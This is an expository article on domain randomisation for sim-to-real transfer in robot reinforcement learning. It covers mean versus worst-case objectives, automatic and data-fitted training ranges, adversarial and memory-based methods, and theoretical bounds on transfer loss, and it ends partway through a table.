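# Domain randomisation and training on broad distributions: robustness without formal guarantees

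## Training on many environments, and what a guarantee would mean

Domain randomisation trains a robot's control program, or another learning system, in simulation while randomly varying features of the simulated world such as friction, masses, sensor delays and lighting. Engineers hope that a program that does well across thousands of different simulated worlds will also do well in the real one, which differs from all of them. Training on broad collections of real data relies on the same idea, but the variety comes from the world instead of a random number generator. Neither approach comes with a proof of how the finished system will perform in the conditions it meets, and much of the research concerns how far strong average results can substitute for one.

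### A robot on unknown floors

A four-legged robot might have to walk through buildings whose floors nobody has measured. Some floors might be rubber, others polished stone, and a few wet. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to each moment of walking. It is high when the robot moves at the requested speed, lower when it slips, and zero once it has fallen. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting pose to a fall or a time limit. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward.

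On a real robot this would mean many falls, so the attempts happen in a *simulator*, a program that computes how bodies move and touch. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of simulator error, including physical effects that the model leaves out, badly estimated parameters, and the computation of motion in discrete time steps. Simulators often underestimate friction, for example, and a policy trained that way may send commands too weak to move the real robot. Training can also reinforce behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulated physics. According to Muratore and colleagues, researchers agree that better simulators alone will not eliminate the mismatch between simulation and reality.

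Domain randomisation gives up on finding the one correct simulated floor. The engineers choose which properties to vary (the environment parameters, written together as ξ) and how probable each value should be (the training distribution, written p(ξ)). For the walking robot, ξ might hold the friction of the floor, the mass of the load and the delay between command and motor. Training then repeats a short loop:

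1. Draw a value of ξ from p(ξ), say friction 0.43, load 2.1 kg and delay 12 milliseconds, and set the simulator accordingly.
2. Run an episode with the current policy, recording observations, actions and rewards.
3. Change the network's weights slightly, so that actions which led to high reward become more likely.
4. Go back to the first step with a fresh draw.

In practice, many simulated robots run in parallel and each update uses a batch of episodes, but the logic is the same. The policy usually does not receive ξ as an input, because no sensor on the real robot measures the friction of the floor. Training must therefore produce either one gait that works tolerably everywhere or a policy with some memory. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with memory can adapt within a single episode, for example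 by shortening its stride after the first few slips. This still counts as *zero-shot transfer*, which means using a policy in a new environment without further training there.

Drawing ξ once per episode is the usual choice, although Muratore and colleagues remark that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. In practice, redrawing ξ at every time step would make the learning signal much noisier and can make the simulation physically unrealistic. For example, if the simulated cubes in a stack change size at every step, they lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves although nothing has pushed it.

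### Where the method came from

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s a group at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution in simulation to produce controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the effect of noise in a detailed simulation of the robot, using parameters measured on the real one. When they added more noise than the real robot has, some evolved controllers came to depend on the extra noise and failed on the hardware. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the randomness should change from trial to trial, because controllers can come to rely on noise that is always present. For a T-shaped maze, he varied the corridor width (13 to 23 cm), the starting angle and the length of the lit stretch randomly on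 every trial. He hypothesised that controllers that succeed reliably under such variation will transfer to the real robot however crude the simulation is. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning. They trained a drone's collision avoidance entirely in synthetic hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, then flew the drone indoors, where it had some collisions. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated images alone and called the method domain randomisation, the name still used today.

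Domain randomisation is now routine in robot learning. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, call it "a dominant paradigm in robotics" for moving policies from simulation to the real world. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, list it among the main techniques for both perception and dynamics. By autumn 2026 it was also part of graduate teaching. Lee's lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), cover it among the practical tips, alongside reward design and motor delays. Lee credits a GPT language model with much of the drafting. These sources give specialists' judgements about normal practice, not counts of papers or robots.

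### The mean and the worst case

The loop above has a precise objective. Write R(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π earns on average over episodes in environment ξ, usually with later rewards discounted a little. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the largest value of

J(π) = E[ R(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Muratore and colleagues identify the outer average, over environments, as the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which has only one environment. This average also causes most of the difficulty with guarantees, as a toy case shows.

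Suppose there are 100 kinds of floor, all equally likely in training, and scores run from 0 to 1. Policy A walks perfectly on 99 of them and falls immediately on the other. Policy B is a little slow on all 100.

| | Score on 99 floors | Score on the last floor | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If randomised training works as intended, it produces A. Someone who judges policies by their lowest score in any environment would choose B. A is the better policy by the measure the engineers chose, so more training will not change the result.

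The ranking depends on the probability q of the bad floor. A's mean is 1 − q, so B overtakes it once q exceeds 0.05. If the trained robot is then used in a building where one floor in ten is bad, A averages 0.90 and B still averages 0.95, so A is worse even on average. The training distribution did include the bad floor, but only a tenth as often as the robot now meets it. Useful *coverage* therefore depends on how often conditions appear in training, as well as on the range of conditions included.

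How much a rare failure affects the average also depends on the reward function. In the drone training of Sadeghi and Levine, each step earns at most 1, and a collision earns zero and ends the episode. A crash therefore loses only the reward that the drone would have gone on to collect, so enough good flights can outweigh it. Fujinami and colleagues study a problem without any such limit, the linear quadratic regulator. In this standard control theory exercise, a controller keeps a linear system near rest without using too much effort, and the cost grows with the square of the deviation. If a controller fails to stabilise some group of systems that has non-zero probability in training, its average cost is infinite. In that setting, a policy like A could never have the better average.

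Worst-case reward can also fail to distinguish between policies when one environment is impossible for all of them. If we add a 101st floor of frictionless ice on which no policy can walk, both policies have a worst case of 0. One solution is to compare *regret*, the best reward achievable in an environment minus the reward that the policy achieves there. Both policies have zero regret on the ice, since no policy could do better. If a perfect score is achievable on the other floors, A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 0.05, so comparing largest regret does distinguish them.

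### Three meanings of "unseen"

Engineers test a policy on *held-out* environments, which they kept out of training, and report that it works in conditions it wasn't trained on. Such claims vary widely in strength. Kirk and colleagues distinguish them using a simulated task with two parameters, friction and the strength of gravity. During training, either parameter can vary between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training environments lie along two edges of a square, with none in its interior.

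A test at friction 0.7 and gravity 1 lies on one of those edges. That exact value may never have come up in training, but the test is still a new draw from the training distribution. Much of the benchmark evidence comes from tests of this kind. In Procgen, a suite of computer games with program-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce. A policy can fail even this test if it has memorised its 200 levels.

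A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combines two values that each occurred in training but never together, so a policy may have learned nothing about how friction and gravity interact. If engineers sample friction and load independently for the walking robot, training covers the full range of combinations, and few combinations of those two parameters will be new at test time. New combinations remain possible wherever training linked two properties, for instance if heavy loads only appeared on dry floors.

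A test at friction 0.2, or at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5, involves values outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to produce the right behaviour in such tests. They do not rule it out, but they think it requires something more, such as built-in prior knowledge or adaptation during use. A wider training range should also help, even if the test value falls outside it.

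Researchers often summarise such tests with the *generalisation gap*, which is performance on the training environments minus performance on the held-out ones. A small gap is desirable, but it doesn't by itself show that a policy performs well. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it performs equally badly on both sets of environments.

Strictly, a real floor is not a draw from p(ξ), because it has properties that ξ leaves out. A simulated floor may be a flat plane with one friction coefficient, while a real one has seams, damp patches and carpet that gives underfoot. No setting of friction, load and delay reproduces the carpet, however wide the engineers make the training range. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variability, the real world might look to the model like just another variation. Transfer depends on the omitted properties not mattering much,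 or on some randomised property having a similar effect. Jakobi had thought about this more carefully than many later researchers. He wanted large random variation in features invented for the simulation, so that controllers would learn to ignore them, and small variation in features modelled roughly right, so that controllers would tolerate the error.

### What a formal guarantee is

A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a stated property holds for every environment in a defined set, or with at least a stated probability. An example would be a proof that the policy keeps the robot upright for sixty seconds on every flat floor with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and with any load up to 5 kg. Testing the policy successfully at a thousand friction values in that range would not prove this, because friction is continuous and the policy might fail between two of the tested values. A proof needs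 some further fact, such as a limit on how fast the robot's behaviour can change as friction changes. A probabilistic guarantee, for example that the policy keeps the robot upright on at least 99 per cent of floors drawn from p(ξ), is weaker and often easier to prove. It does not establish whether the floors of a given building resemble draws from p(ξ).

Either version depends heavily on assumptions. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove anything about learning performance from the bare description of a collection of environments. They offer no proof, but a simple example shows why. The bare description allows a collection in which the new environment reverses the effect of every motor command, and no amount of training on the others would prepare a policy for that.

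In robust control, a long-established branch of control engineering, the engineer specifies a set of systems that the real one might be, then looks for the controller with the best worst-case result over that set. Fujinami and colleagues analyse a version in which the set comes from data. They assume the real system is linear with random noise, estimate its parameters from N experiments, and draw an ellipsoid around the estimate. If N is large enough, the ellipsoid contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, and it shrinks as N grows. Robust control then minimises the largest regret over all systems in the ellipsoid (the textbook version minimises the largest cost), while domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn from a distribution centred on the same estimate. A worst-case bound over the ellipsoid applies to the real system whenever the ellipsoid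 contains it, so the bound fails with probability at most δ, as long as the system is linear and the noise is of the assumed kind.

Domain randomisation on a walking robot normally comes with no comparable guarantee. Lee tells students that it can improve robustness when the real system falls within or near the variations in training, but that it does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. In 1997, Jakobi described his hypothesis as a proposed methodology rather than a bold claim that an experiment could prove or refute, and he warned that his guidelines could not guarantee success every time. The weak point is that the method requires enough variation of the right kind but does not specify beforehand how much is enough. If a controller fails on the hardware, one can always say that the variation was insufficient.

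Engineers accept this partly because a controller built for the worst member of a set can be too cautious on all the others, as B is on 99 floors out of 100. Such a controller is also harder to compute. Fujinami and colleagues note that solving their robust control problem takes demanding optimisation methods even for a linear system whose full state the controller can observe, whereas ordinary gradient descent is enough to optimise average performance and extends readily to non-linear systems. Legged robots are strongly non-linear because their feet make and break contact with the ground several times a second.

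## How the range of training environments is chosen

An engineer who trains a policy for average reward has to choose which environments to average over. If the training distribution leaves out conditions like those on the real floor, the policy may fail there. Including floors that the robot will never encounter may make the policy slower or less precise, because it has to handle those too.

### Ranges set by hand

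The simplest procedure takes a measured or estimated value for each parameter, adds a margin on both sides, and keeps the resulting range fixed throughout training. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) used it for racing quadrotors, small drones with four propellers, in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator had a detailed flight model that drew on real data, and they varied the following properties around that model.

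| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Thrust and torque coefficients (force and twist from a propeller at a given speed) | ±10% |
| Body drag | ±10% |
| Inertia | ±10% |
| Mass | ±5% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | up to 40 ms |
| Starting position | ±0.5 m horizontally, ±0.3 m vertically |
| Starting velocity | ±0.5 m/s on each axis |
| Starting orientation | ±20° |
| Starting rotation rate | ±25° per second |

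The real drones weigh 220 g, give or take 3 g, so a mass range of ±11 g is more than three times as wide as the actual spread. The policy issues 50 commands a second, so the longest delay spans two commands, during which a drone at its top speed of 22 m/s covers almost 90 cm. Geles and colleagues say they randomise despite their accurate model because individual drones differ and the aerodynamics are complex. Variation also prevents the policy from memorising one sequence of commands for the track, since the same sequence would produce a different flight each time.

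The other drones in a race are also part of the environment, but their variation cannot be expressed as a percentage, so Geles and colleagues drew whole opponents at random. With probability 75 per cent, the opponents were earlier saved versions of the learning policy, with recent versions more likely. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four of which had learned to fly fast with no awareness of competitors.

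Ranges like those in the table treat each property separately. Suppose a drone has weak thrust, a heavy frame, high drag and a long delay, each in the worst tenth of its range. The training range includes that drone, but if the draws are uniform and independent, it appears in only about one episode in 10,000. Real changes often affect several properties together. An extra camera, for example, adds mass, drag and inertia.

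Engineers also have to find the margins, which they can do by trial and error. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's robotics team had earlier spent months doing this to teach a robot hand to turn a block. The team adjusted the ranges in simulation, tested the resulting policy on the robot, and adjusted them again. This slightly weakens the claim of zero-shot transfer. The policy gets no training on the real robot, but the engineers keep the ranges whose policy worked there, so success on that robot is weaker evidence that the policy would work on a second one than it seems.

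### Letting the policy's results move the range

To replace the manual loop, Akkaya and colleagues introduced *automatic domain randomisation*. The engineers still choose which parameters can vary, but the policy's test results determine how far. For the robot hand, the procedure was:

1. Set both ends of every range to a value calibrated on the real robot, so that training begins in a single environment.
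2. Pick a parameter and one end of its range at random. Fix the parameter at that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run an episode and store the number of goals the policy achieves, such as turning the cube to a requested orientation. An episode stops after 50 successes in a row, a drop or a time-out.
4. Once an end has 240 results, average them. If the average is 20 or more, move the end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone. Then discard the 240 results and start collecting again.

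About half of all episodes are edge tests like this. In the rest, every parameter varies within its current range. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.

The size of the cube illustrates the steps of 0.02. In the simulator, the edge length is 57 mm × e^(0.15λ), where λ is the number the algorithm adjusts. At λ = 0, the cube has its normal size of 57 mm. The averages below are invented, but the thresholds and the formula are real.

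| Batch of 240 tests at the upper end | Average successes | New upper end, λ | Largest cube in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.00 | 57.00 mm |
| First | 26 | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| Second | 22 | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| Third | 15 | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| Fourth | 9 | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| Fifth | 21 | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |

The average can fall even while the cube stays the same size, because the ranges of the other parameters have widened and made each test harder. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm, roughly λ = −1 to λ = 1. Each end had therefore moved a net distance of about 50 steps, which takes at least 12,000 edge tests per end for this parameter alone. The range for gravity had grown to 6–14 m/s², although the real hand only ever works at 9.8, so this range can help only indirectly, by standing in for other errors in the simulation or by forcing the policy to adapt.

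Widening the range gradually also makes learning easier. In simulation, Akkaya and colleagues compared their growing range with four fixed ranges of different widths, taken from an earlier automatic run. Training took longer on wider fixed ranges, and the growing range reached good performance sooner than any of the fixed ones. They suspect that with a hard enough task and a wide enough range, a policy trained from scratch would never learn, because it would hardly ever earn a reward.

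Because the thresholds apply to averages, a range can widen even when the policy often fails. A policy that achieves 50 goals in 40 per cent of the tests and none in the others averages 20, which is enough to widen the range. The procedure also sets only one parameter to its limit at a time, so it can keep widening all the ranges even if the policy fails whenever a large cube, a slippery surface and a long delay occur together.

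### The widest distribution that keeps success above a threshold

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn the same intuition into an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, DORAEMON, needs a rule that marks each episode as a success or a failure, for example whether a robot arm has pushed a box to within some distance of its target. It then looks for the training distribution p with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over the possible values of ξ:

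maximise H(p), subject to G(π, p) ≥ α.

Here G(π, p) is the probability that policy π succeeds when ξ comes from p, and α is a success rate the engineers choose. Training alternates between improving the policy and changing p. Each change to p must be small, so Tiboni and colleagues limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

DORAEMON estimates the success rate under a proposed distribution by reweighting episodes it has already run. Suppose 2 of the last 10 episodes took place on slippery floors and 8 on ordinary ones, and the proposal would raise the share of slippery floors from 0.2 to 0.4. Each slippery episode now counts double, and each ordinary one counts 0.75, because the share of ordinary floors falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If the policy succeeded in all 8 ordinary episodes and one slippery one, its estimated success rate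 is (8 × 0.75 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0.8, compared with the 0.9 it achieved in those episodes. The proposal passes if the required success rate α is 0.75 and fails if α is 0.85.

This removes the need for separate edge tests, and Tiboni and colleagues report that their method consistently needed less simulated experience than automatic domain randomisation. However, the estimate depends heavily on a few episodes in the region where the new distribution puts more weight, and it can be too high. If success is below α after a change, the algorithm temporarily stops widening the distribution and moves to the nearby one with the highest estimated success. Tiboni and colleagues found this back-up step crucial for recovering performance.

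Their illustration is a motorised cart that has to hold its position on a frictionless slope, which can tilt up to vertical in either direction. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, no policy can hold the cart on slopes steeper than 30°. With α at 0.5 and a uniform distribution, even a perfect policy could end up training on slopes of up to 60°, half of which are impossible. With α at 0.9, the range would stop at about 33°. Automatic domain randomisation would stay around 30°, because it tests at the edge of the range and every test beyond that angle would fail.

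A success rate of α therefore applies only to the final training distribution, not to the full range of possible environments, as Tiboni and colleagues point out. They add that a policy trained with a lower α can still generalise better, because its training distribution is wider.

### Ranges fitted to recordings

Neither automatic domain randomisation nor DORAEMON uses data from the real system while the range grows. If recordings exist, engineers can instead ask which simulators would have produced them. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe this as maximum-likelihood estimation. The recording is a list of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The fitted distribution p is the one that maximises

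Σ log E[ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ], with ξ drawn from p.

P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that simulator ξ moves from state s to state s′ under action a, and the sum runs over all recorded transitions. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution p.

Fitting the distribution by maximum likelihood can produce a narrow or a wide range, depending on the recorded data. In a simple narrow case, there are two candidate friction values, 0.4 and 0.6, and two recorded slides. Friction 0.4 gives the observed slides probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, while friction 0.6 gives them 0.2 and 0.1. Putting all the weight on friction 0.4 yields a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. An equal split averages the probabilities for each slide, yielding only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the fit discards the higher friction.

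Now suppose the two slides are most probable under different friction values. The first has probability 0.6 under friction 0.4 and 0.05 under friction 0.6, and the second has the reverse. Either value alone has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, but an equal split has 0.325 × 0.325, or about 0.11, so the fit keeps both values. The floor's friction might really vary, or the simulator might lack some effect that looks like a change in friction, and the calculation gives the same result in both cases.

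DROPO, a method of this type that Tiboni and others published in 2023, fits the centre and spread of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over all parameters together, so it can represent links between them. For instance, if the recordings mostly reveal the ratio of a motor's strength to the robot's mass, the distribution can pair strong motors with heavy robots and weak motors with light ones. Its search doesn't use derivatives, so the simulator can be a black box. Fickinger and colleagues also describe two alternatives. DROID adjusts the simulator until its motion is close to a single human demonstration, and BayesSim trains a model to predict likely parameters from recordings. They report that DROPO outperformed both, along with plain uniform ranges, on standard benchmarks.

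Fitted ranges depend on what the recordings contain. A robot that stood still while the engineers recorded it provides almost no information about friction, and recordings from one dry building give no reason to include wet floors. More data from the same building does not help, and can remove the remaining variety. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted spread shrinks to zero as data accumulates, under assumptions that include a perfect match between the real system and one of the simulators. This is ideal if the robot will stay where the engineers recorded it.

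### Training on the environments that go badly

Even with a sensible range, uniform sampling may result in most of the training taking place in environments that the policy already handles well. Several methods therefore train more on environments where it does badly. EPOpt, from 2016, runs the policy in a batch of randomly drawn simulators, keeps the episodes with the lowest rewards, say the worst 10 per cent, and updates the policy on those alone.

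Averaging over only the worst episodes changes which policy counts as better. Policy A falls on one floor in 100 and scores perfectly on the rest, so its overall mean is 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the slower but reliable policy B. Over its worst tenth of floors, A has one failure and nine perfect scores, so it averages 0.90 and B is better. Over the worst quarter, A averages 0.96 and is better again. The two policies tie at a fifth. Keeping every episode gives ordinary domain randomisation. Keeping a smaller fraction moves the objective towards the worst case but leaves fewer episodes to learn from.

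*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, from 2017, replaces the random draw with a second network that pushes the robot. This adversary's reward is the negative of the reward for the robot's policy, and the two train in turns. The engineers must limit the adversary's strength, because a network with unlimited force could knock over any robot and the policy would learn nothing. Akkaya and colleagues tried trained adversaries on their simulated hand. They also tried a simpler method, in which they created a network with random weights for each episode and mixed its commands into those of the policy. The random networks were weaker opponents, but policies trained against them transferred better to a different set of simulations. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because the disturbances were more varied.

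Hard environments are useful only if a policy can learn to handle them, and a network that searches for low reward has no way to recognise which ones those are. Consider three floors:

| Floor | Best achievable score | Policy's current score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry rubber | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wet stone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Frictionless ice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises reward keeps choosing the ice, because nothing the policy learns there will raise its score. A generator that maximises regret chooses the wet stone instead. If the policy improves to 0.88 on that floor, the regret there falls to 0.02 and the generator moves on to the rubber. Regret is always zero in an impossible environment, so this generator does not favour one.

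In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score. PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates it by training a rival policy alongside the one the engineers want. The generator's reward is the estimated regret, which is the rival's score minus the policy's score, so the generator is rewarded only for environments that the rival can solve and the policy cannot. The quality of the estimate depends on the rival. If both policies fall on a difficult but walkable staircase, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator gets no more reward for the staircase than for an environment that no policy could solve.

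Regret also includes losses that a policy could not have avoided with the information it had. Suppose two buildings look the same from the entrance, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong first turn ends the episode. The best possible score in each building is 1, but a policy that cannot tell them apart averages at most 0.5 across the two. Regret therefore stays at 0.5 or more in at least one building however long training lasts, and a generator may keep choosing that building while the policy has other weaknesses that training would fix.

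Tiboni and colleagues mention another criterion, from a 2020 method by Mehta and others, which rewards a sampling network for finding parameters under which the policy behaves noticeably differently from normal. This avoids estimating the best achievable score, but a difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a failure, since a robot may be right to slow down on wet stone.

### Memory and the hidden parameters

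A policy with memory can adapt to the hidden ξ within an episode, because it can compare the push it commanded with how far the foot then slid, which can't be done from the current observation alone. Tiboni and colleagues feed their network a fixed number of past states and actions. Geles and colleagues, like Akkaya and colleagues, use an LSTM, a network that carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next and updates them at each step.

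Akkaya and colleagues tested in simulation whether the policy's memory served this purpose. Over 10,000 trials, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which settled at roughly 4 seconds. Erasing the memory partway through a trial slowed the next flip, but the policy then recovered. Redrawing all the physical parameters mid-trial also slowed the policy and caused more drops than erasing the memory did, presumably because the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old environment.

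They also trained a small separate network to read the memory and predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of an episode but over 80 per cent accurate within seconds. Accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's cube stayed between 50 and 60 per cent, probably because this policy turns the cube slowly, so mass affects it less than size does. In the simpler task of turning a block, accuracy for size rose from 68 to 83 per cent as the training ranges widened. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the wider ranges may not fully explain the improvement.

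This kind of adaptation takes time, and the simulated hand was much more likely to drop the cube during the first few flips. The walking robot's first step onto a wet floor could end the episode before its memory can help.

### Teachers that see what students cannot

Learning a task and learning to infer ξ at the same time is difficult, so engineers often split the work. Lee's 2026 lecture notes cover this approach under the heading of privileged information. The engineers first train a *teacher* policy that receives the true ξ as an input, since the exact friction values and masses are available in the simulator. They then train a *student*, the only one of the two policies that is deployed on the real robot. The student receives only what the robot's sensors would provide, together with a history of recent readings and commands. It learns to reproduce the teacher's action in each situation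 instead of discovering good behaviour by trial and error, and to do that it has to extract the relevant parts of ξ from its history.

If the teacher controls the simulated robot while the student learns, the student sees only the situations that a competent walker gets into, and has no example to follow after its first mistake. Akkaya and colleagues let the student act and trained it to match the teacher's choices in the resulting situations. They had a different purpose, which was to move a trained policy into a new network architecture without losing months of progress, but the copying works the same way.

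A drawback of the split is that the student has no cautious test steps to copy, because the teacher is given the friction and never needs them. When the history is too short to identify the floor, imitation pushes the student towards a compromise between the teacher's actions on different floors, which may suit none of them. For example, if the teacher would pass an obstacle on the left in one environment and on the right in another, averaging the two actions steers the student into it.

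A milder use of the same privileged information involves no copying. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the value network, which predicts future reward and is used to help judge whether an action was better than expected. The robot doesn't need the value network after training, so Akkaya and colleagues gave that network the exact positions and velocities of everything in the simulation, while the policy received noisy estimates. Tiboni and colleagues likewise gave the true ξ only to the value network.

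### The cost of width

A policy that must work under very different dynamics may act too cautiously in each of them. Tiboni and colleagues describe this as trading optimality for robustness, and Lee discusses it under the heading of a trade-off between robustness and precision. A simplified walking task shows how the trade-off arises. At each step, the robot's reward equals its speed, but every floor has a speed limit above which the robot falls and earns nothing. Training draws the limit uniformly from a range, and a policy without memory must use one speed for all floors. In the last row, the policy has memory, so the robot takes one slow step at speed 0.5, works out the limit from it, and walks at the limit for the other nine steps.

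| Limits in training | Speed learned | Mean reward if the real limit is 1.0 | Mean reward if the real limit is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 1.5, with memory | 0.50, then the limit | 0.95 | 0.77 |

On a floor with a limit of 1.0, the *sim-to-real gap* (the best possible reward minus the trained policy's reward) grows from 0 to 0.10 to 0.25 as the range widens. Memory reduces it to 0.05. On a floor with a limit of 0.8, both policies trained on narrower ranges fall. The memoryless policy trained on the wide range still falls on a quarter of its training floors. It moves at a speed of 0.75 because the extra speed on the other floors raises the average reward by more than the falls lower it.

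Engineers who measure their hardware carefully can use the narrower ranges in the table. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same series of commands to the real hand and the simulated one, found that the joints moved differently, and added simulated tendons and pulleys until the two matched better. They report that this improved performance significantly, even though they went on to randomise widely. The 2026 drone policy had an accurate model, nearly identical machines and ranges of 10 per cent or less. It trained in about 27 hours on a single graphics card, not counting the training of its fixed pool of opponents. The policy for the Rubik's cube accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. Each added source of variation gives a policy more to learn, but the tasks differ far too much for the width of the ranges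 alone to explain the difference in training.

Supporters of wide ranges point out that engineers cannot measure some physical properties well. A Rubik's cube has 26 visible pieces that press on each other and bend slightly, and models on the market vary greatly in how far out of line a face can be before the cube jams. Akkaya and colleagues calibrated their simulated cube only roughly and relied on randomisation for the rest. Measurements also go out of date as a robot's tendons stretch and engineers replace parts. When the team put an old block-turning policy back on its rebuilt robot, it did much worse than before.

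Recent work mostly combines the two. Geles and colleagues put modest margins around a model based on data. Fickinger and colleagues use recordings to set both the centre and the width of the training distribution, and the linear analysis by Fujinami and colleagues in 2025 also centres it on an estimate from experiments. These approaches suit a system that engineers can measure before use and that changes little afterwards. A robot that will work in unfamiliar buildings needs a wider range than any recording supports, and engineers still have to judge what those buildings will be like to decide how much wider. The automatic methods don't settle this, because a likelihood measures how well a distribution explains data already recorded, and a success threshold measures what the policy can handle in simulation.

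## What can be proved about an unseen environment

Engineers cannot check from inside a simulator whether a building they have never visited lies within the training range. Theorists have therefore proved upper limits on how much reward a policy can lose in the real environment, assuming that this environment is one of those in training and that training works perfectly. Each condition their theorems need can fail in practice.

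### A family of candidates that includes reality

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models the simulator as a set of M candidate environments. The candidates have the same states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities, the chances that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. One candidate behaves exactly like the real environment, but nobody knows which. An episode lasts H steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so no policy's total reward can fall more than H below the best possible total.

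For every training episode, the simulator picks one of the M candidates with equal probability. Chen and colleagues analyse an ideal policy rather than a particular learning algorithm. They assume that training returns the policy with the highest average reward over the M candidates, out of all policies that can base each action on the full history of the episode. They bound this policy's sim-to-real gap, the reward it loses in the real environment compared with the best policy for that environment. Unlike earlier theory on transfer from simulation, their analysis uses no training data from the real system.

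The obstacle is that nobody knows what the ideal policy does, only that no other policy has a higher average. Their Lemma 1 is a short argument that uses this fact to bound the gap.

Take any other policy whose gap is at most C in every one of the M candidates, and call it the reference policy. The trained policy's gap in the real environment is then at most M × C, for the following reasons:

1. The reference policy's gaps average at most C, because none of them is larger than C.
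2. The trained policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The best achievable reward in each candidate is the same whichever policy we look at, so the trained policy's average gap is also at most C.
3. The trained policy's M gaps therefore add up to at most M × C.
4. No gap is negative, because no policy can beat the best achievable reward. A single gap, including the one in the real environment, therefore cannot exceed the total.

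The factor M comes from the last step and is unavoidable in general. With 100 floors, a policy that loses 0.01 on every floor has C = 0.01, so the lemma's upper bound on the trained policy's loss on the real floor is 1. Policy A from the earlier example, which falls on one floor in 100, has the same average loss, so training could return it, and it loses 1 if the real floor is the one where it falls.

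### The cost of finding out which environment is real

To use the lemma, Chen and colleagues need a reference policy that does well in every candidate. The policies they construct use a complete description of all M candidates and spend part of the episode finding out which one is real.

The easier case is a *separated* family, in which any two candidates have at least one state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ, adding up the differences over all next states. The reference policy picks two remaining candidates, goes to the state where they differ most, and repeatedly tries the action that distinguishes them. It then discards the candidate under which the observed outcomes are less likely. It repeats this until one candidate is left, then follows the best policy for that candidate until the episode ends.

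Chen and colleagues assume that in every candidate, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The best route to the revealing state depends on which candidate is real, so the reference policy tries each candidate's route in turn for 2D steps. A journey that takes D steps on average takes more than 2D at most half the time, so a full round of 2MD steps succeeds with probability at least one half. The reference policy needs up to M − 1 eliminations, and the number of samples for each grows as 1/δ⁴, so its loss grows as DM²/δ⁴. Lemma 1 then multiplies this by M.

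If two candidates are almost identical, δ is close to zero and this bound becomes useless. For this case, Chen and colleagues use an optimistic reference policy, which starts with the candidate that offers the highest reward per step and follows the best policy for it. The policy loses no reward by following the wrong candidate as long as it receives the reward it expected. If the reward falls short, the observed transitions must also differ from the predicted ones. Once the mismatch is too large to be chance, the policy discards the candidate and tries the next most promising one.

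The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The symbols ν, d, L and ε in the third row describe an infinite family and are explained in the next subsection.

| Family of environments | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
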